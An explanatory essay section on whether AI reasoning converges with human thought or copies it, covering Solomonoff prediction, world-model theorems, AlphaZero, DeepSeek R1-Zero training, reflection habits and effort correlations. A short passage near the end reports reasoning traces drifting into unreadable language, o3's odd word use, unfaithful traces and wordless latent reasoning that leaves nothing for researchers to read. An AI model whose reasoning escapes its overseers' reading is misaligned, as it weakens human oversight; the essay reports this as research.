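When b is near 0, the system identifies items perfectly but can only guess which are closer. When b is one half, it scores 75% on both tasks. With many items, doubling their number roughly halves identification accuracy. A small network trained from scratch closely followed the predicted trade-off, and large models that handle images and text showed similar limits. Nurisso and colleagues suggest that this may be why people and such models both struggle to keep track of several objects. If they are right, machines share this weakness with people but did not copy it from them.

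### One ideal predictor or many

A more ambitious argument concerns prediction in general. In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that considers every program a general-purpose computer could run. Each program has a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. The predictor discards programs whose output doesn't match the data so far and averages the predictions of the rest according to their weights. After 010101, a short program that repeats 01 outweighs the longer programs that print 010101 and then something else.

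This predictor comes with a guarantee. If a program of ℓ bits captures the true rule behind the data x, then, as *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) sets out,

log₂ [ P_true(x) / P_ideal(x) ] < ℓ

however long x becomes. The left side is the total number of extra bits of surprise that the predictor suffers from not knowing the rule in advance. Pretraining also works by reducing surprise, since it lowers −log p for each token. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes a related result of Solomonoff's, that the total squared error of the predictions also has a fixed limit, so that they converge on those of someone who knows the rule. Two ideal predictors with no contact would therefore end up agreeing, because both would end up right.

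The weak point is that a program's length depends on the programming language. Switching languages adds at most c bits to any program, where c is the length of a program that translates one language into the other. Theorists often ignore this constant, but if c is 1,000, two ideal predictors can start out disagreeing about the probability of a sequence by a factor of up to 2^1000, and the disagreement fades only as the data grow. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concedes that, for any short sequence and any continuation of it, someone can choose a language in which the ideal predictor expects that continuation.

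A thousand bits is very little compared with the trillions of tokens in pretraining. But the constant can be any size, and it matters most when data are scarce, as in a new kind of problem. The *Treatise* suggests giving the predictor everything already known, perhaps all of science, before the new data, so that the choice of language hardly matters. Pretraining does something similar, but mostly with human writing. If two learners agree because they both started from the same human writing, their agreement is at least partly the result of copying.

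No physical system can run Solomonoff's predictor, since there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which of them will ever produce another digit. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that saying brains and models approximate the predictor undermines the answer to the language problem. Defenders answer that problem by pointing to long-run agreement between predictors that use different languages, but no approximation that a computer can run has the same long-run behaviour. An argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, which *Solomonoff induction* (2026) takes up, helps explain why. For any predictor a computer can run, someone can write a program that works out the predictor's next guess and prints the opposite. The predictor then gets every digit wrong, even though the output follows a definite rule.

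The no-free-lunch theorems of machine learning raise a broader objection, because they show that no learning method is best in every possible world. If all 16 sequences of four binary digits are equally likely, a learner that expects another 0 after 000 does no better than one that expects a 1, since each is right in one of the two remaining cases. *Solomonoff induction* concludes that there is no universal learning method, and no universal set of starting assumptions for Bayesian learners either. This limits Cannell's claim that all intelligence relies on something like Bayesian inference, since two systems could both update their beliefs in the Bayesian way and still disagree because they started with different expectations.

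The no-free-lunch theorems do not rule out convergence, because they average over every possible world, and in most of those worlds the past is no guide to the future. People and machines learn in the same world, where objects last and can be grouped into kinds. But the theorems do imply that any convergence has to come partly from that world and not from the logic of learning alone.

### What a capable agent has to know

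In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that an intelligent agent can react to what it senses without an internal model of the world, because the world is its own best model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent must have such a model if it is good enough at a wide enough range of goals.

Their theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe and can reach from any other. The agent has at least two possible actions, and the probabilities of their outcomes never change. It receives goals made up of as many as n subgoals, and its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can observe its choices can then work out the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

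√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The proof relies on offering the agent choices. Suppose pulling a lever opens a gate with a probability that an outsider does not know. The outsider asks the agent to choose between two goals for the next 100 pulls, having the gate open at most 60 times or having it open more than 60 times. A competent agent picks the more likely goal. The outsider learns the probability by changing the cut-off and observing where the agent's choice switches. The agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) must therefore have contained that information.

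With δ at 0.1, the error for a 50–50 event is at most about 0.11 for goals of up to 51 subgoals and about 0.03 for goals of up to 501. But for an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the permitted error at 51 subgoals is nearly seven times the probability itself, so two excellent agents could have very different expectations about unlikely events. Agents that pursue only the immediate result of their next action need no such model.

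Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their world, which makes it more relevant to real systems.

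The theorem gives good reason to expect capable agents to know similar things about a shared world, but it doesn't establish how they store or use that knowledge. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. A huge table listing the right action for every situation and goal would satisfy the theorem without doing anything that resembles thinking. Agents can also differ in what they know, because an agent can perform perfectly on every goal without knowing which of two simultaneous changes caused the other.

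### The best method depends on its costs

Resource rationality is an attempt to derive the algorithm as well. The idea is that a good solver weighs the benefits of thinking against its costs. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, expresses this as choosing the computation c that maximises

max_a E_c[u(a)] − cost(c).

The first term is the expected reward of the best action a, given what the computation has revealed. The second is the time, energy or memory the computation uses. Classical decision theory has only the first term, so it ranks actions but not ways of deciding between them. Adding the second explains why shortcuts that sometimes fail can still be rational. It also gives an argument for convergence, since two solvers with the same problem, rewards and resource use for each computation should generally have the same best method.

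Different limits on time and memory favor different ways of searching a list. Suppose a club keeps a sorted list of its 1,000 members' six-digit numbers and wants to find one of them. One method is to look at the middle entry, discard the half that cannot contain the number, and repeat. The number of candidates falls from 1,000 to 500 to 250 and so on, so the search takes at most 10 comparisons. Another is to build a table with a slot for each of the million possible numbers, showing where each member appears in the list, so that every search takes one step.

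The table saves about nine steps per search, so it is the better method when those savings outweigh the work of building it and the memory needed to store it. It would be impractical for a clerk with paper but worthwhile for a computer with spare memory and millions of searches to do. Both methods give the same answer to every query, so a test of accuracy could not distinguish them. A timing test could, because doubling the list adds one comparison to the halving method and nothing to the table lookup.

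Griffiths uses the Rubik's cube as an example. Computers have found the shortest solution to every position, none longer than 20 moves, and store the solutions in an enormous lookup table. The fastest human solvers take about 50 moves, but their methods fit in a short booklet and include subgoals, such as finishing one side first. Griffiths sees subgoals as a consequence of limited computation, though people tend to regard them as part of intelligence itself. A system with enough computation could plan to the end without them, which may be why experts sometimes find the moves of Go programs alien.

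Griffiths traces other features of human thought to two more limits. A lifetime gives a person less than a million hours of experience, so people must learn quickly from few examples, which requires strong expectations about what the world is like. GPT-3 trained on over 400 billion tokens, as many words as someone would produce by talking non-stop for more than 5,000 years. People also cannot copy the contents of one brain into another, so they need language, teaching and institutions to accumulate knowledge, whereas machines can copy what they have learned directly. Griffiths concludes that if machines do not share these limits, there is no reason to expect them to have the resulting traits.

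Griffiths's argument is the most serious theoretical one against convergence with humans, because it keeps the logic of resource rationality and changes only the resource limits. It has weakened somewhat since 2020. Reasoning models do a fixed amount of computation per token and have to write more tokens to do more, so dividing problems into parts is useful for them too. Griffiths also expects machines that face human limits, such as space probes with little power and slow communications, to develop human-like traits.

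His argument also suggests a way to detect copying. If a model has a human trait but not the limit that explains it in humans, the trait probably came from human text. If the model has both, as with subgoals in reasoning models, the trait alone is not enough to tell whether it was copied.

Machines with learning systems like ours could still develop different minds. According to an essay in Asterisk, the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes predicts that AI researchers will eventually converge on a brain-like design. He divides the brain into a general learning system and a mostly innate system that supplies its rewards. Humans and squirrels have learning systems with largely the same structure, but different rewards lead humans to learn social deception and squirrels to learn to bury nuts.

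### Hard tasks and their few solutions

Another argument for convergence is that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions are more likely to resemble each other. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Dan Yamins made this argument about networks in 2024 and called it the contravariance principle. Curve fitting is similar, in that far fewer smooth curves pass through twenty points than through two.

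*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turned the idea into theorems about networks, which process information in layers of simple units. Two networks match weakly if weighted sums of one network's units reproduce the activity of the other's, and strongly if individual units correspond one to one. The first theorem shows that if two networks match weakly at two successive layers, the units in the earlier layer that the task forces them to use must match strongly. For example, if that layer has 1,000 units and the task requires at least 800, at least 80% of its units have a counterpart in the other network.

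A second theorem extends agreement between two networks backwards from their outputs. If the networks differed at an earlier layer, the later layers would generally turn that difference into different outputs. Agreement at the last layer therefore implies agreement at the layer before it, and so on back through the network. On this basis, Yamins and Nayebi consider convergence between artificial networks and brains probably inevitable for minimal solutions to sufficiently hard tasks.

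"Minimal" means, roughly, that no layer contains redundant units. Without some such condition, difficulty alone does not determine whether a system uses the halving method or the lookup table, since both perform perfectly. Yamins and Nayebi argue that large models may be closer to minimal than they look, because making them larger still improves their predictions, which suggests that they use the extra units. They also speculate that evolution favours lean brains to save energy, but they say that researchers still need to measure how minimal brains and models are. It is also unclear whether training tends to find the rare exceptions to the second theorem.

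The theorems apply to networks that do the same task, so extending them to people and reasoning models requires a further assumption. People did not evolve to predict the next token, and models answer many questions differently from people. The theorems seem better suited to explaining why models resemble one another. The Platonic representation hypothesis, a related idea, concerns networks trained on different tasks.

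Yamins and Nayebi cite experiments in which harder tasks made the activity of separately trained networks more alike while their weights became more different. This is an example of what philosophers call multiple realisability, in which different physical arrangements do the same job, as when an octopus and a human both feel pain despite having very different nervous systems. Multiple realisability is an objection to convergence when different algorithms compute the same thing, as two ways of searching a list can, but not when the same algorithm runs on different hardware.

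### Which levels the arguments reach

Shepard's law, Solomonoff's predictor and the world-model theorem concern what a system computes. They constrain how it generalises, what it predicts and what information its choices must contain, but they allow any algorithm that produces these results. The objections from the no-free-lunch theorems and the additive constant also concern what a system computes, and they are much weaker when learners share a world and have plenty of data.

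The case for convergence is weaker at the algorithmic level. Researchers can use resource rationality to select a method only after specifying the computational resources each method uses, which differ between people and machines. The contravariance theorems apply to the internal steps of networks, but only under conditions that people and models may not meet. None of the arguments in this section implies convergence at the physical level.

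Theory therefore gives more reason to expect capable systems to acquire similar knowledge than to process it in similar ways. It also makes the neglected third answer, that machines are unlike humans but like one another, more plausible than it first appears. Machines have abundant memory, vast training data and the ability to copy what they learn, which could push them towards the same methods and away from ours. Testing whether this has happened requires examining particular algorithms, such as those researchers have recovered from networks that do addition. Good performance does not establish why a model trained on human text resembles humans, since it could have become capable by copying human methods or by arriving at them independently.

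## What happens when human examples are removed or changed in training

The most direct way to tell whether a system copies human thinking or arrives at it independently is to change what the system learns from and see whether it still resembles people. Researchers have taken this furthest in board games, where a program can learn from the rules alone. With reasoning models, they have removed or altered human examples in the later stages of training, but the models were still pretrained on human text.

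### Games without human players

AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by learning to predict moves in human games. AlphaGo Zero (2017) began with only the rules and random weights. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program uses these outputs to guide 1,600 simulated continuations, and this search usually finds a better move than the network would have picked alone. Training then adjusts the network to better predict the search's choice and the game's result, so later searches start from better estimates. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0.

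DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on expert human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within a day. During training, AlphaGo Zero discovered many things that Go players study, including several joseki, standard corner sequences that players had worked out over centuries. It later came to prefer variants that players hadn't known. It also learned in a different order from human players. Beginners learn about the ladder, a zigzag chase that can cross the whole board, in one of their first lessons, but AlphaGo Zero mastered it only late in training.

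AlphaZero applied the same method to chess. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then the leading chess program, it won 155 games and lost 6. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath and colleagues probed its network for human concepts. To probe for king safety, for example, researchers run the network on many positions, record its internal activity, and look for a weighted sum of that activity that predicts a conventional chess program's king-safety score. If the same sum also predicts the score on new positions, the network's activity contains information about king safety.

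Many human concepts passed this test, although AlphaZero was trained without human games and was not rewarded for human-like play. Many became predictable only during one stretch of training, at about the time AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was developing fastest. But a probe finds only the concepts that researchers think to look for, and it can detect information that the network never uses.

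In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues looked for chess knowledge that AlphaZero has and humans lack. They compared AlphaZero's games with human games and found features that appeared only in AlphaZero's. They then extracted candidate concepts from the network, using complex positions selected with the help of its training history. Four of the world's top grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new positions. All four improved. The sample is small, and some of the gain could be practice, but the result suggests that humans can learn at least some of AlphaZero's extra knowledge. The researchers attributed part of the remaining difference to aims, since AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions on the assumption that both sides play perfectly, which no human opponent does.

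AlphaZero is good evidence that a system can arrive at the same knowledge as humans independently, because it had no human games to copy, but it is poor evidence that such a system will also think as humans do. It searches tens of thousands of positions a second, which no human does, and engineers built that search in, so AlphaZero didn't discover the value of looking ahead for itself.

The method is also hard to transfer to reasoning in general. Even random play in chess produces some wins, so a program can learn from its first games. A language model with random weights would produce gibberish and almost never solve a maths problem. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that reinforcement learning has nothing to reward if a model never produces a correct attempt.

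### Rewarding answers alone

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, kept pretraining but removed the many human worked solutions that developers had usually shown a model before reinforcement learning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the resulting model, R1-Zero, in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could find. The longer version of their report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), adds that human-written solutions often leave out the checking and reflection a learner needs.

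R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion weights. For each problem it wrote 16 attempts. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and there was a separate reward for putting the reasoning between two markers, with the answer after it. Nothing depended on what the reasoning contained. The training method scored each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem:

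A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and all follow the format. Each right attempt then scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training reinforces or discourages each attempt according to its score. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

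After 10,400 rounds of this training, accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. The average human competitor scores far lower. R1-Zero's reasoning traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives. In one much-quoted trace, it interrupted its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

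DeepSeek counted ten reflective words, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found that they became five to seven times as common during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. DeepSeek takes this as a sign that the model learned different forms of reflection at different stages. But at step 8,200 the engineers doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. The use of "wait" surged at about the same time, so the higher limit may partly explain the increase.

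Part of the growth in length may also have come from how the method scores attempts. Liu and colleagues noticed that it divides each attempt's score by the number of tokens in it, so a wrong attempt of 1,000 tokens receives ten times as much penalty per token as one of 10,000. This encourages longer wrong answers. When they removed the division and a second bias in the formula, their own models stopped writing ever longer wrong answers and were just as accurate.

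This can't be the whole explanation for R1-Zero. The same quirk favours short correct answers, yet on 500 maths problems Liu and colleagues found that the average correct response grew from 621 characters in the base model to 4,965 in R1-Zero. Some of that growth probably comes from R1-Zero solving harder problems, which need more work. Longer traces may also help for a more general reason. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) argues that when any learner chooses among m possible answers, its error grows in proportion to m^(2/d), where d is the number of dimensions along which the inputs vary. With d = 2, picking one of 1,000 answers directly has a relative error of 1,000, but three successive choices among 10 have a total of only 30. Past a certain number of steps, further splitting increases the error. Like the earlier arguments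 for working in steps, this one doesn't depend on human text.

### What it costs to sound human

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a problem. DeepSeek attributes the switching to the base model's training data, which was mostly in those two languages. The reward did not depend on wording, so training did not discourage the switching.

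DeepSeek also tested the effect of rewarding wording, using a smaller model that mixed languages in the same way. It added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning trace that were in the target language. Without this reward, the model kept to one language less and less as training went on. With it, the model was consistent throughout, did about as well at mathematics, and did slightly worse at coding. The small drop in coding performance suggests that what readers want from a trace differs slightly from what helps the model. Bilingual people also mix languages, and every word in the model's mixture came from people, so the mixing isn't alien in itself.

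DeepSeek restored human examples to the training of R1, the version meant for the public. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's traces in a natural, conversational style, another model used these as examples to rewrite more, and people checked the results. R1-Zero had tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek warns that R1's vivid, human-sounding traces "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and do not show that the model has acquired human-like intelligence.

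The first model trained on the rewritten traces scored 59.0% on AIME, down from R1-Zero's 77.9%. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of examples. Later stages of training raised the AIME score to 79.8%, but on a Chinese mathematics olympiad the finished R1 scored 78.8%, below R1-Zero's 88.1%. DeepSeek changed several things between the two models, so the gap can't be attributed to human style alone.

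### Where the habit of checking came from

Guo and colleagues write that self-checking and reflection "seemed to emerge organically" during reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues tested this by running DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero started from, on the 500 maths problems before any reinforcement learning. It already reflected on its own work fairly often, using phrases such as "Aha!" and "We should verify". In one response, it wrote the stage direction "*awkward silence*", followed by "Wait, I'm overthinking." The stage direction doesn't help solve the problem, so the model probably got it from people's writing.

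The wording also varied between model families. Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote "double-check" and "re-examine", while Llama models, from Meta, tended to write "think again". Liu and colleagues suspect that differences in pretraining data explain this. This fits the copying answer, since these phrases do nothing to solve the problem.

Reinforcement learning made R1-Zero reflect more often, but it is less clear that reflection made it better. Liu and colleagues took problems on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. On nearly half of the problems, the reflective responses were no more accurate. This comparison may slightly understate the benefit of reflection, because a model may be more likely to check its work when an attempt is already going badly. Liu and colleagues also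 accept that reflection may have helped during training by making the model explore more.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, ran the experiment that comes closest to settling where such habits come from. They gave two small pretrained models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, identical reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started out poor at the game, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

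The researchers looked for four habits that human experts also use: checking results, abandoning an approach that fails (backtracking), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning. To test whether this explained the gap, they had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write Countdown solutions that displayed the habits, and briefly trained Llama on those solutions. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or outperformed Qwen.

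Two controls make this result convincing. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with meaningless placeholder tokens of the same length, Llama stayed at about 30–35%, so extra computation alone was not the cause. When they used only solutions that displayed the habits but ended in the wrong answer, Llama did just as well as with correct ones, so it needed examples of how to search for a Countdown solution, even if the search failed.

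They then changed the pretraining data, which bears more directly on the role of human text. Checking and backtracking were rare in 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical writing, perhaps because authors tidy up their work before publishing. The researchers selected documents that contained the four habits, had a model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. Reinforcement learning then brought Llama up to Qwen's level. After training on the same amount of mathematics in the same format, but with little sign of the habits, Llama improved only slightly under reinforcement learning.

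Liu and colleagues found something similar with another set of tests. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 6.8% on five mathematics benchmarks after reinforcement learning. A version given further pretraining on maths questions and answers scored close to zero just before reinforcement learning, but averaged 20.7% after it.

What a model has read therefore greatly affects what it can learn from reward. But in Gandhi and colleagues' main experiment, Llama started with all four habits, and training strengthened only checking and backtracking while the other two faded. Countdown rewards trying many combinations quickly, and setting subgoals may not have helped much. Other tasks might favour a different mix. The habits seem to have come from text, which looks like copying, but the task seems to have determined which ones the model kept, which looks like convergence.

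Other replications suggest that a model can learn to correct itself without sounding human. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports the same kind of training on ten pretrained models. All ten became more accurate and nine wrote longer responses, but they developed different patterns of behaviour. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes a replication by Xie and colleagues in which a model learned complex self-correction without ever writing "wait" or "aha". If models need self-correction but not the human phrasing, self-correction is more likely to be a general feature of problem solving.

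R1-Zero might also have picked up its habits from another AI, since DeepSeek acknowledges that some web pages in its pretraining data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. To rule out reasoning traces as a source, DeepSeek repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1-preview. After about 10,000 training updates, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the version Alibaba had trained in the ordinary way. This result makes copying from earlier reasoning models an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't make copying from people any less likely.

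### New abilities or better selection

If reward only picks out what a pretrained model can already do, reasoning models owe their abilities to text and reinforcement learning adds little more than reliability. Yue and colleagues defend roughly this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

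pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a pretrained model solves one problem in 20% of its attempts and another in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 45% and the pretrained model 11%. With 256 attempts at each, the pretrained model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still solves only the first.

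Yue and colleagues found this reversal across several model families, training algorithms, and tests of mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better when k, the number of attempts per problem, was small, and their pretrained versions did better when it was large. The pretrained versions could already produce the reasoning traces that the trained models wrote. Distillation, by contrast, could give a model patterns of reasoning that it had lacked. DeepSeek's results are consistent with this. A 32-billion-weight Qwen model scored 47.0% on AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, while another of the same size that learned from R1's traces scored 72.6%.

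DeepSeek largely agrees that reinforcement learning works with material from pretraining. It reports that pretraining on large amounts of mathematics and code lets the model generate plausible candidate solutions, from which reinforcement learning can select the good ones. The dispute is over how much this selection can add to the model's abilities.

The pass@k test has two weaknesses as a measure of what a model can do. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guesses hundreds of times will sometimes be right without sound reasoning. A language model also gives at least a tiny probability to almost any sequence of tokens, including every proof, so if "the model could already produce it" means only that the probability is above zero, no training could add an ability. The claim becomes interesting when the probability is large enough to matter in practice, say one in a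 few hundred, which is roughly what Yue and colleagues' method can detect.

The result from Yue and colleagues may also depend on how the training problems are chosen. Under the scoring formula, a model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. If it first practises on slightly easier problems, it may improve until it sometimes solves the hard ones and can then learn from them too. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes Yue and colleagues' conclusion, arguing that training with a curriculum, an ordered series of problems, can take a model beyond its pretrained version. A long series of small selections can lead to solutions that the starting model would never have found in practice.

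Yue and colleagues' finding therefore seems sound for the training they examined, but it doesn't show a limit on reinforcement learning in general. It also covers only models from early 2025 or before, and would be hard to extend to models that now solve open problems in mathematics.

### Learning from wrong answers

Instead of removing human examples, researchers can replace them with a machine's and see which train a model better. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) used three standard problem sets with human-written solutions. They had Gemma-2-27B-IT, a Google model, write up to 64 solutions to each problem, and sorted these by whether the final answer was right. They then trained smaller pretrained models on the human solutions, on Gemma's solutions with right answers, or on those with wrong answers. The table gives the best accuracy each model reached. The last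 column is for human solutions that Gemma had paraphrased.

| Test and model | Human | Machine, right answer | Machine, wrong answer | Human, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, Gemma 2B | 29% | 38% | 40% | – |
| School maths, Llama 8B | 39% | 58% | 59% | – |
| Competition maths, Gemma 2B | 17% | 23% | 19% | 20% |
| Competition maths, Gemma 9B | 30% | 34% | 32% | 37% |
| Programming, Gemma 2B | 22% | 29% | 26% | 28% |
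| Programming, Llama 8B | 40% | 49% | 43% | 45% |
| Programming, Qwen 1.5B | 28% | 47% | 45% | 46% |

In every row, training on the human solutions gave the worst results, even though they were all correct. Chandra and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that machine-written solutions are closer to what the model being trained would have written itself, so it has less to adjust. At the start of training on competition maths, Gemma 2B's average error in predicting the next token was 0.86 on the human solutions and 0.58 on the machine's wrong ones. The paraphrases also support this explanation, because rewording the solutions improved the results even though the researchers had told the Google model to keep them correct and add no detail.

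The other explanation is that a wrong answer doesn't make the whole solution wrong. In a sample of ten solutions by the Google model with wrong answers, six had only minor problems, while four of ten with correct answers were fundamentally flawed. One of these four counted the ways to choose four courses from six if English and at least one mathematics course are compulsory. It counted some combinations twice and missed others but still reached the correct answer, 9, so training that rewards correct answers would have rewarded it.

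This tolerance has limits. Chandra and colleagues had the Google model write thoroughly bad solutions, full of invented formulas, and trained Gemma 2B only on those. Its accuracy fell to 8%, although it could predict these solutions as easily as good ones. On Countdown, where a single mistake makes the answer wrong, Gemma 2B reached 36% after training on correct solutions and 16% after training on wrong ones. Gandhi and colleagues found no difference between correct and wrong solutions on the same game, but their models then went through reinforcement learning, which could correct the errors and keep the habits.

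The experiment is some evidence against a simple version of the copying answer, because close imitations of human reasoners might be expected to learn best from human solutions, and these models did not. Llama and Qwen also learned well from solutions by a model that a different company had built, which may mean that machines share a style that people don't. Such a style would be only weak support for the answer that machines are unlike humans but alike among themselves, because it concerns the text that models write and not the process behind it. Developers also train their models on similar data, and the models that learned from the solutions were small, with 9 billion weights at most.

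### Reasoning that leaves ordinary language

If training rewards only correct answers, reasoning traces could eventually become completely unreadable. R1-Zero's mixing of languages was an early sign. Gandhi and colleagues saw another in Qwen, which wrote out its checks early in training, with remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but later tried one combination after another without comment until something worked. In 2025, OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research reported that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, used words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "vantage" in its traces in ways that their ordinary English meanings don't explain.

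How far such drift goes is uncertain. Shorter notes and private meanings are not necessarily alien, since Vygotsky thought people's inner speech changes in the same way when nobody else has to follow it. Some evidence also suggests that models remain tied to the language they learned from. *All Code, No Thought* (2025) reports that current models struggle to reason in ciphered text, even when they can translate the cipher. A strange trace also doesn't prove that the model's reasoning is strange, because traces don't always reflect the process that produced the answer.

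A more radical approach is to do without words. Normally, a language model turns its final internal state, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks one token and discards everything else about that state. Coconut, a method that Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, feeds the state itself back in as the next input. Writing Q for the question and H for the network, the k-th "thought" is

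z_k = H(Q, z_1, …, z_(k−1)),

and the model goes back to words only for the answer. Since a thought need not be any particular word, it can hold several possible lines of solution at once. On some puzzles that involve finding a path through a network of logical relations, such methods have done better than written reasoning.

Yerram, He and Choi (2026) compared Coconut with its successors in *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models*. On school maths problems, a Llama model with about a billion weights scored 61.9% when it wrote out its steps in a compact notation, using 27 tokens on average. When it used six wordless thoughts instead of the tokens, it scored 45.3% with Coconut and 54.0% with Sim-CoT, the best of the later methods of this type. Their own method makes each thought an average of several tokens. On another set of maths problems, it scored 62.1% with about five thoughts, compared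 with 65.0% for written reasoning with about 13 tokens.

Those problems need very little reasoning. When Yerram and colleagues moved to competition maths, where reasoning traces are about 350 tokens long, the best wordless method was only about 40% as accurate as written reasoning. They conclude that the usual tests make these methods look more useful than they are.

None of these methods removes human influence either. Each begins with a model pretrained on text and uses written traces to teach it to reason without them. Coconut replaces the written steps with internal ones, one at a time, starting with the first. Sim-CoT trains a second network to recover each written step from the corresponding internal step, which pushes the internal steps to carry the same content as the words. A model trained this way could still process that content in an unfamiliar way, for example by pursuing several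 solutions in parallel. Researchers would have no written trace to read, so they would have to look for the difference in the model's timing, errors or internal activity.

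## Whether hard problems cost people and models the same effort

Psychologists time people's answers because a delay can reveal mental work that can't be observed directly. If someone takes three seconds to add 21 and 48 but four to add 27 and 48, the extra second probably came from carrying the one. The nearest equivalent for a reasoning model is the length of its reasoning trace. A model that writes more on the problems people are slow to solve may face the same demands as they do, and may even work in a similar way.

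### Seconds and tokens

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), De Varda and colleagues gave volunteers and DeepSeek-R1 the same problems from seven tasks. These ranged from arithmetic and logic to the ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The researchers timed people to the millisecond but counted tokens for the model because, according to MIT News, the time a model takes depends more on its hardware than on the effort it puts in.

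Their measure of likeness is a correlation between logarithms:

r = Corr(log tokens, log response time)

The correlation r is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no such trend. Taking logarithms turns equal ratios into equal steps, which suits quantities with many small values and a few huge ones. If three problems take people 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and a model writes 100, 300 and 900 tokens on them, the tokens triple each time the seconds double, so r is exactly 1. But r would also be 1 if the model wrote 100, 110 and 121 tokens, because r measures whether time and tokens rise together, even if one rises far more steeply than the other.

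The correlation between people's effort and the model's averaged 0.57 within tasks and was 0.97 across the seven task averages. Arithmetic took the least effort for both people and the model, and the ARC puzzles took the most. De Varda and colleagues found a similar match in five other reasoning models.

The 0.97 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. It rests on seven task averages, which preserve only the broad differences between tasks, and the tasks differ in many ways. For example, a sum fits on one line, while an ARC puzzle can fill several large grids and people have to colour in their answer cell by cell. Any quantity that is small for sums and large for ARC puzzles will correlate well with both seconds and tokens, perhaps even the amount of material in the question. Task averages could also line up perfectly even if trace length did not predict which problems *within* a task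 take people longest.

Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, left out the ARC puzzles, tested two OpenAI models on six tasks, and found a correlation of about 0.89 across task averages. With only six points, the usual 95% interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.99. The correlation of 0.57 is lower but more informative, because it comes from comparing problems of the same kind. It leaves about two thirds of the variation in people's times unexplained.

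### The exchange in PNAS

*PNAS*, the journal that carried the study, published three critical letters in 2026, each with a reply from de Varda and colleagues.

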